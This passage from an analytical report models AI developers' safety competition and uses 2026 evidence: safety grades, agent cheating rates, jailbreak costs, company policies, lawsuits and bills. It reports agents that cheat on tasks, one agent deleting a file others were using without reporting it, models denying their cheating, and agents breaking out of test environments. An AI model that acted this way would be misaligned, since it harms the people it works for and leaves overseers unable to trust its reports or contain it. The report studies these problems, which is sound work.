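| Labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is the first change made, but only 39 percent if the labs already count all the hazard they create. The contest and the labs' failure to count all the hazard reinforce each other, so the gap can't be divided uniquely between them. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

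Gan also calculates what happens if one lab alone cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule. The other two labs cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The rivals slow down because each is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller, a modest slowdown by one lab would instead make the others speed up.

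More safety research does not remove the pressure either. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the labs would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

### Unequal motivation with the same average

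None of these studies of AI development reports the effect of making motivation more unequal while keeping its average the same (a mean-preserving spread), which would show whether inequality is itself harmful. Han and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, Tsoy and Gan use identical players, and Armstrong and colleagues vary only capability. Polborn varies motivation but does not compare groups with the same average motivation.

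Some of the formulas still allow the comparison. In Polborn's example, if four players each value the prize at 0.1, the chance of a catastrophe in the best equilibrium is 5.2 percent. If the values are instead 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25, the average is the same but the chance rises to 11.7 percent. Any inequality with the same average raises the risk, because at least one player is then more reckless than the average.

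Fudenberg and Koh's main results are for two firms with identical payoffs, but one extension allows their profits to differ. If the hazard is not too high, permanent pacing is possible only if both firms prefer it to racing each other. Both did in the earlier example with a hazard of 7 percent. If β, the harm a firm suffers from its rival's progress, is instead 0.16 for one firm and 0.04 for the other, the average is still 0.1, but the second firm now prefers to race. Racing together gives it 9 percent (growth of 16 percent minus the 7 percent hazard), while pacing gives it 8 percent. It therefore refuses to pace, and pacing fails for both firms, however strongly the first prefers it.

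The race in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a mixed answer. Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that enmity is either 0.5 for both, or 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. The leader's safety depends on the runner-up's enmity, and either team is equally likely to be the runner-up:

| Leader's lead in capability | Chance of disaster, equal enmity | Chance of disaster, unequal enmity |
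|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25% |

In the closer race, inequality in enmity lowers the risk on balance. A runner-up with an enmity of 0.8 raises the risk from 60 to 75 percent, but one with an enmity of 0.2 lets the leader be completely safe. With the larger lead, the leader was already fairly safe, so a runner-up with low enmity reduces the risk by less than one with high enmity raises it.

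The published comparisons that hold the average fixed come from outside AI. Examples are Noori and colleagues' study of an epidemic, Merhej and colleagues' study of learning agents, and the Valencia experiment by Brandts and colleagues. None includes a prize for finishing first.

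## How real developers differ and respond to one another

A model can't predict whether unequal motivation makes a group of developers less safe without a figure for each developer's motivation, and nobody has such figures for real companies. Outsiders can see some of a company's safety work and some of the results, but they have to infer how much the company stands to gain from being careful.

It is difficult to infer developers' motivation from their effort because the same effort can have different causes. One company may test its models thoroughly because an accident would drive away its customers, and another because the law requires it. Their testing looks alike until the law changes. Motivation is even harder to infer from results, which also depend on skill and luck.

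| | What outsiders can see | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Public statements, lobbying, the kind of customers a company has | A company can say it cares without giving anything up |
| Effort | Published policies, test reports, some delays | Much safety work is private, and a policy is cheaper to write than to follow |
| Results | Independent tests, known accidents | Careful companies look harder for problems and so find more |

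### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares nine developers, mainly on effort. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using published material and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. On its scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The table also gives the scores from the institute's previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

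| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 |

The three leaders' scores hardly changed, while xAI's fell by almost half and DeepSeek's by more than half. Among the eight companies in both editions, the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39 and the lowest score from 0.98 to 0.47. This resembles the case in which developer D cuts its effort and A, B and C hold steady. If the leaders had been matching the least careful company, their scores should have fallen much further.

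However, six months is a short time for such a reaction, and the two editions are not strictly comparable because the institute added two indicators on current harms. Small changes in grade also mean little. OpenAI, for example, dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03.

The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information. Openness can win customers and please regulators, whereas preparing for a catastrophe mostly benefits other people, so the grades fit the idea that companies put more effort into work that benefits them. This evidence is only suggestive, because existential safety is also a harder problem.

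The index is a poor guide to motivation. The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' leadership on safety. It also finds that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI send reassuring public messages that do not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The institute publishes the grades to put pressure on companies, so a company's score may rise partly because it is responding to the index.

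Budgets and staff numbers would measure effort more directly, but the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* noted that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market. On staff, the Future of Life Institute reports only that it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is weaker than evidence that no such team exists.

Even an accurate safety budget would leave out the cost of delaying a release. Suppose a company could earn $500 million a month from a finished model but delays its release for two months to test it. The delay costs the company $1 billion, none of which appears in its safety budget. Judged by budgets alone, a rival that spends $100 million on safety staff and releases its model immediately would seem to be making more effort.

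### Differences between models from one company

Tests of finished models measure results. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One test measures how often an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) cheats instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

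Each model faced 25 such scenarios several times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Grok 4.7, from xAI, in 50.9 percent. But Google's models ranged from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of any model.

A single cheating rate for Google would depend on which of its models people use. If Gemini 4 Neon handled 90 percent of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash the rest, agents would cheat in about 13 percent of tasks. With the proportions reversed, they would cheat in about 57 percent. Anthropic's models differ too. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. This drop more likely came from improved methods than from a more than tripling of Anthropic's reasons to care about safety.

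The research organisation FAR.AI measured a different result in July, which it described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The table sets these results beside the index scores:

| Company | Index score | Cheating in Gray Swan's test | Safeguards in FAR.AI's test |
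|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Fable 5.2) to 14.1% (Opus 5) | Held (Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) | Held (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Broke for under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | Broke for under $300 (Grok 4.5) |

The measures roughly agree on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but not on Google. Google's grade is close to OpenAI's, but one of its models was as easy to break as xAI's.

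Developers' ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, in which an attacker plants commands in material that an agent reads. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested older models on hacking tasks, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs, compared with 7.8 and 9.1 percent for two Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

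Some of these gaps may be due to chance. With the margin of error, Gray Swan's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 ranges from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and the top of that range is just below the figure for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Asking the models would not settle the matter. The UK's AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

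A gap as large as 0.8 to 50.9 percent is unlikely to be an accident, and it shows that some developers release much less reliable agents than others do. It does not show whether the developer of the worse agent cares less, knows less or has not yet fixed a problem that others have fixed.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies show how they plan to react to one another, because some of the promises depend on what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability, such as one that could seriously help with a biological attack, until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

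That version added a clause about competitors. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI sets itself four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
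4. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The clause therefore permits a partial response. Under the weakest-link rule, A would drop all the way to D's level, but OpenAI promises to stay above it.

The third condition is weaker than it looks when several companies apply it. In the earlier example of independent accidents, A, B and C each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and D had a 5 percent chance, so the total risk was 5.3 percent. If A relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises to 1 percent, the total becomes 6.1 percent. A might call that a small change. If B and C reason the same way, the total reaches 7.8 percent, almost 50 percent higher than at the start, even though each of the three still has only one-fifth of D's risk.

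Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, argues that there was little to relax, because the document is not much of a commitment and OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, the new version also reduced the four risk levels to two, High and Critical. That change did not necessarily weaken the framework, since OpenAI was already willing to release models at the two lower levels.

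OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. In it, OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop the older framework, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's policy sets a firm requirement but allows an exception if a rival is careless. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made a more limited promise, with stronger ones that apply if its rivals are far behind or have contained the risk. Both companies would be most careful when their closest rivals are careful too. If nobody knows how careful a rival is, OpenAI's requirement still applies, because OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed before making an exception. Anthropic's stronger promises, however, don't apply until it has evidence that one of their conditions is met.

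Both policies depend on the least careful developer among those near the frontier, rather than the least careful in the world. OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival releases a high-risk system, and Anthropic's promises depend on competitors whose models are comparable or close behind. Mistral came last in the index, but its low score alone would not trigger either policy.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers, and that some of them had made the promise depend on competitors. The institute's reviewers called this "moving goalposts", and the institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its February change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system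 has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Policies on military work changed in the same way. The four companies had banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those bans and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. This shift is consistent with the more restrictive companies lowering their standards in response to the less restrictive ones. However, they all had the same new customers to gain, so each could have made the same decision independently.

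Developers have therefore put in writing that they might do less if a rival does less, and some have cited competitors when weakening a promise. This is good evidence that rivals affect what developers promise, but weaker evidence that they affect effort, because a company can drop a promise and keep doing the work. Anthropic seems to have done so later in 2026. According to *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a critical commentary, it paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) after seeing how its models were learning to act from the data, without waiting for a rival to stop first.

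### When one developer raises the standard for others

Developers also copy careful practices. The best-documented example is the safety framework, which 11 other companies adopted in some form after Anthropic published the first one, by GovAI's count. More recently, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a published framework that now describes risks in more detail.

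But developers may have been responding partly to the law, not only to one another. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union.

The investigations after the break-ins of summer 2026 are another possible case. OpenAI let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outsiders had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. Anthropic then planned an independent review of its own incidents by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and developers' safeguards.

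OpenAI's example may have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse a review, although Anthropic had its own reasons to want one. The standard that spread was also limited. The investigators who reviewed OpenAI concentrated on one week in July, but OpenAI has said that its staff saw signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

In an earlier and clearer case of Anthropic reacting to OpenAI, Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The disclosure gave Anthropic information it could use immediately, and checking old records did not slow down its next model. Practices like this probably spread more easily than a pause, which is worth less to each company if its rivals don't join.

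However, developers do not automatically adopt each other's good methods. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences some developers already use, yet attackers could still break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The developers of both models could have learned from competitors' defences, but they had not adopted enough of them or had not made them work.

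### What a fixed update rule leaves out

People in the epidemic model choose between two actions and switch according to a single copying formula. Real developers have options that this formula does not describe, such as announcing in advance how they will react. OpenAI's clause is a plan for an event that may never happen, which makes it more like the strategies that Hauser and colleagues studied in repeated games than like imitation. Unlike Grim, which never returns to cooperating, the clause limits how far OpenAI may go.

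There are also few leading developers, so one that acts alone is more likely to influence the others. In a population of 1,000, one person who takes a precaution can hardly expect to influence the rest. A company with two or three close competitors knows that they will notice if it slows down and may respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can pause on its own and still rely to some extent on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. They use this to put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date in any equilibrium. The model assumes that firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

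Outsiders can influence developers too. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. METR's review may not have been the main cause, since the July break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to make the change. But none of the models includes an evaluator that finds and reports faults, because their players change their behaviour only in response to their own payoffs or those of other players.

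Developers can also publicly ask for different rules. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a slowdown to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. Amodei then outlined legislation in November, while opposing a general pause.

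These calls came from companies that had weakened their own promises to pause. Doing both can be consistent in a weakest-link game, because a developer that gains nothing by being careful alone may gain a lot if everyone has to be careful. Such a developer would refuse to act by itself but ask for a common rule, and its call for one would be evidence of fairly high motivation.

Companies may also support a slowdown out of self-interest. A company gives up nothing by supporting one until a binding rule exists, and a company that is behind gains if the leaders slow down. This makes Musk's support hard to interpret, since xAI got a failing grade in the index. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh add that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A company could therefore support a slowdown whether it is careful, careless or merely wants less competition.

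Political spending is more informative because it costs money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that began with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations for the latest quarter, and funds that support AI safety had become a major force.

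People within the same company can also disagree. Brockman, a senior figure at OpenAI, donated money to oppose regulation, while its chief executive later supported a slowdown. The July letter came from employees rather than the companies themselves. A model that gives each company a single motivation leaves out these disagreements. If one side gains influence within a company, its safety effort can change even if its rivals do nothing.

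### The case for imitation

Developers may still act partly by imitation. Companies know little about how their rivals' safety budgets affect profits, but they can see when a rival releases a model and whether customers like it. A company might therefore copy a successful rival's release speed without knowing whether speed caused the success. Fu and Ramazi give a similar example, in which firms copy the market leader's product features.

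Different developers sometimes release models close together, which seems consistent with their responding to one another but can also happen by chance. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the July edition of a newsletter about AI safety, covered new models from OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Meta. If three companies each release a model every two months at unrelated times, all three releases will fall within some two-week period in about one cycle out of six. The government also affected the timing of OpenAI's release by asking the company to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed what the model could do. Hiscott and colleagues note that the government had earlier made a similar request to Anthropic.

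The safety frameworks are better evidence of whether companies imitate one another. A company can copy a document with risk levels and planned safeguards more easily than the staff and habits behind it. If companies were imitating one another, their frameworks should look alike but vary in substance. The Future of Life Institute found something close to this. Five companies have published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. At xAI, nothing connects a breach of its thresholds to the decision whether to release a model.

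However, companies that wanted to satisfy a regulator cheaply would produce the same kind of document. The idea that companies imitate whichever company earns most also does not fit the index well, since the three leaders' scores barely changed while several others' fell. The leaders would have copied a careless company only if they saw it doing better than they were, and a company such as Mistral may not have looked worth copying.

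Developers may also reason strategically about some decisions and imitate their rivals in others. Pausing a training run has large enough consequences to justify working out how rivals will react, whereas a company may set the usual length of its safety tests by looking at what others do. A careless but successful rival could then lead other companies to shorten their tests, even though they would not copy its attitude to catastrophe.

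The two explanations predict different timing. An imitator would cut its safety effort only after a careless rival had prospered. A company that plans ahead might cut as soon as it expected the rival to gain, or not at all if it expected an accident to ruin the rival first. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need dated records of safety budgets and test periods, along with what each company knew about the others at the time. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes under its competitor clause, and such an announcement would provide one of these dates.

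## Ways to raise the lowest safety effort

Most of these models hold each developer's motivation fixed, but competitors and governments can change it. Either can pay a reluctant developer or sign a contract with it, and governments can also impose a legal minimum. Which approach works depends largely on how the developers' efforts combine.

### Paying the least motivated developer

In 1990, Vicary extended Hirshleifer's analysis by letting players give each other money, according to *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016). A gift can leave the total unchanged under the sum rule, because the recipient contributes more and the giver less. Under the weakest-link rule, it can raise the smallest contribution, and even the giver ends up better off if the players' preferences differ enough.

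A company that receives cash with no conditions may spend it on something else, so the payment has to depend on effort. In the earlier example, developers A, B, C and D have motivations of 9, 7, 6 and 2, and under the weakest-link rule D limits everyone to a safety level of 1. Suppose the others pay two thirds of D's costs, which cuts its cost per unit of effort from 1 to 1/3. D's stand-alone level rises to 5, and so does the ceiling for the group:

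| Developer | Payoff at a level of 1 | Payoff at a level of 5, before the others pay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| B | 3.9 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The subsidy costs 3.3, and A, B and C gain about 12.2 between them before paying it.

Each of them would still prefer the other two to pay. Caparrós and Finus model this as a choice of whether to join an agreement whose members maximise their combined payoff. Without payments, no agreement that raises the lowest effort can last, because it has to include the least motivated player, who does better by staying out. Payments allow at least one such agreement to last.

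An agreement among all four developers fails their test because it gives them 23.0 in total, less than the 24.1 needed to match what each could get by leaving while the other three carried on. An agreement between A and D alone passes. It raises the level to 4.5, and A is about 4 better off even after paying D 1.5, the minimum D would accept. B and C match the new level and pay D nothing.

The subsidy also doesn't ensure that developers choose the higher level, because they may still expect little effort from one another. Caparrós and Finus assume that players choose the best equilibrium. If small errors determine which equilibrium they reach instead, as in Carlsson and Ganslandt's model, applying the same reasoning to these unequal developers gives an outcome of about 0.7, up from 0.1 without the subsidy.

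Under the sum rule, the subsidy to D would achieve nothing, because A would still supply all the effort. Spending the same 3.3 on subsidising A's effort would raise the total from 8 to about 11.6. Under the best-shot rule, too, the money should go to whichever developer does the work. *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) similarly argues that whether a donor should give money or contribute to the public good itself typically depends on how contributions combine.

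Paying a careless rival may also reward carelessness. A fifth of the subsidy pays for the first unit of D's effort, which D would have supplied anyway, and D can spend the money it saves on computing power for its next model. Other developers may pretend to be reluctant in the hope of being paid. In Barbieri and Malueg's model, players could announce their costs honestly because exaggerating them only led to a worse result. A subsidy for high costs would give players a reason to exaggerate.

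Rewarding careful developers avoids this problem. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race in which a safe player can give up some of its own speed to help another safe player move faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. In several scenarios, this sped up development and kept it safe. But under the weakest-link rule, helping A and B doesn't make the group safer unless the prospect of the same help persuades D to change.

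### Contracts that match the lowest effort

Even if a subsidy makes D willing to do more, the developers need some assurance that the others will too. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, propose that each player commit to a reaction function, a rule that sets its investment for every combination of investments by the others. The rules would be smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that nobody can change once they are in place. The process has three steps:

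1. Each player submits a rule and a deposit large enough to cover its maximum investment.
2. A coordinating program finds a set of investments that is consistent with every rule.
3. The program makes those investments from the deposits and returns the rest.

In a weakest-link game, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the lowest investment among the other players. A player who follows this rule never invests more than any other player, so none of their investment is wasted. If all players adopt it, the highest possible investment is an equilibrium, even among strangers who play only once.

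Everyone investing zero is also consistent with everyone matching the lowest investment, so the program has to select the highest consistent level. Gudmundsson and Hougaard deal with this by assuming that players judge a set of rules by the best outcome it allows. It is reasonable to instruct a program to do the same, since every player prefers the same outcome, but the agreement would have to include that instruction.

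Their players are also identical. In the unequal group, D would promise to match the others only up to a level of 1, so the contracts would take everyone only to 1. With the subsidy, D would match them up to 5. The subsidy raises the highest level the group can reach, and matching helps the group reach it, so a group with low motivation and low trust needs both.

Under the sum rule, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, can each contribute up to 10 units, and D insists on contributing nothing. If A, B and C start at 10, each sees the others contribute an average of 6.7 and drops to 6. That average is then 4, and it keeps falling until they all reach zero. This threat persuades D to contribute if D gets back more than 25 cents from each dollar in the pool. If D gets back less, it prefers the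 collapse, and A, B and C would do better to match only one another.

Under the best-shot rule, matching is wasteful, because a second effort of the same size adds nothing.

To use such contracts, developers would have to express their safety efforts as numbers that a program can check. That is easy for deposits into a shared research fund. A delay is harder to verify, because a company can keep developing a model internally after postponing its release. The quality of safety tests is even harder to verify, since a company could spend the agreed $100 million on tests that are unlikely to find anything. An outside evaluator could certify the work, but the contract would then depend on the evaluator's reliability.

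A simpler contract penalises developers that break a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of racing players that can agree to develop safely. A player that breaks the agreement loses speed, while one that never agreed can take risks without punishment. In one set of simulations, the penalty cuts an unsafe player's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and slows the rival that imposes it from 1 to 0.7.

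They found that such agreements greatly increased safe development when it was better for everyone but players would otherwise have developed unsafely. The agreements also left players free to take risks when the danger was low enough for speed to benefit everyone. A regulator would need to know which case applied before punishing all risk-taking. But most of the players willing to commit also develop unsafely if their partner refuses, so one reluctant player can still make another less careful.

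### The antitrust obstacle

Payments and matching contracts both require competitors to agree on how much safety effort to make, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. This problem reached court on 18 September 2026, soon after the leading developers publicly supported a slowdown. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

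Huamani (2026) describes the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that they made this agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence that the coordination began earlier, they cite the July letter from AI company employees, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

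The plaintiffs object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation.

That distinction matters most under the weakest-link rule, because a developer that slows down alone, as the plaintiffs would allow, achieves nothing. The developers would need an agreement or a law. The plaintiffs have a point too, because a joint slowdown could save all four companies money even if it did little for safety, and customers would find it hard to tell such a slowdown from a genuine safety agreement.

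Huamani reports that Amodei's essay asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver, but Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

In *AI & Antitrust* in November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators can use guidance to tell companies which kinds of cooperation the government is unlikely to challenge, but guidance alone would not stop customers from suing. An exemption could protect companies from such suits, though a broad one might also protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

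### When a minimum standard helps

A legal minimum does not require competitors to agree with one another. The table shows what happens in the four-developer example if the law requires the same minimum effort from each and everyone complies:

| Minimum effort for each developer | X under the weakest-link rule | X under the sum rule | X under the best-shot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 8 | 8, 6 or 5 |
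| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8, 6 or 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8, 6 or 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 8, 6 or 5 |

Under the weakest-link rule, even a required minimum of 1 unit of effort helps, because it rules out the equilibria in which nobody trusts the others enough to do anything. A higher minimum raises safety directly. Under the sum rule, a minimum of 1 or 2 only shifts work from A to the other developers. When B, C and D must each supply 2 units, A cuts its effort from 8 to 2, so the total stays at 8. The total rises only when the minimum is above 2. Under the best-shot rule, a minimum of 1 or 2 requires extra effort without raising safety.

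If the law set the minimum at 5, the efficient level under the weakest-link rule, D could gain 1.8 by secretly going back to 1, which would bring everyone back down to 1. If inspectors had a 25 percent chance of catching D, the fine would have to exceed 7.2 to deter it from cheating. Inspections matter more under this rule than under the sum rule, where a developer that cheats reduces safety only by its own share.

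### When a weak standard reduces safety

A minimum safety standard can also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The creator first chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. The two companies share revenue, which rises with the final level of safety.

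In their simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 without regulation. The final level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49:

| | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator earns | Specialist earns |
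|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without the law, the creator supplies some safety because the specialist would not make up the shortfall. Once the law obliges the specialist to reach 0.49, the creator can supply none and still collect half the revenue from a fairly safe product. The specialist accepts this because it still earns slightly more than zero. With this equal split, a minimum just above 0.375 reduces final safety the most, from 0.5 to about 0.375. A minimum above 0.5 can't lower safety, because the final level must then exceed the 0.5 reached without the law.

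Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum on the specialist backfires. With suitable minimums on both companies, safety doubles in the example and both earn more. A verbal agreement could not have achieved this, because the specialist moves last and would save money by adding only 0.25. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for regulation that binds their partners as well as themselves.

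The creator and the specialist are partners in a supply chain, so the model does not show that a minimum for D would make a competitor such as A less careful. The closest case among competitors is the sum rule, where A cut its effort when the law made the others do more. A's cut only offset the others' increase, whereas the creator cut its effort by more than the specialist raised its own.

### What the measures of 2026 leave out

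In the United States, three bills would regulate the most advanced AI models, though none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The European Union already has similar powers. The AI Act has allowed the European Commission to use them on general-purpose models since 2 August, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but it is only a declaration.

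| Measure | What it would require or allow | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Smaller developers face lighter duties or none |
| MONITOR Act (US bill) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Developers of less advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (US discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Developers of less advanced models; most measures start only after 18 months |
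| EU AI Act | Inspections, limits on market access, fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Developers that do not offer their models in the EU |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits | Developers that did not sign, including Google and Meta |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors deliberately left out smaller developers. When they introduced the first version in July, they said that duties should vary with a developer's size and fall mainly on a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This makes sense while only the largest companies can build the most dangerous models. But if smaller developers catch up, as OpenAI expects, a threshold based on size could exclude the companies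 that make the least safety effort. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover them once they caught up.

The EU's fines, by contrast, can take a larger share of a small company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of €15 million, which is 15 percent of its turnover, while the limit for a very large company is 3 percent.

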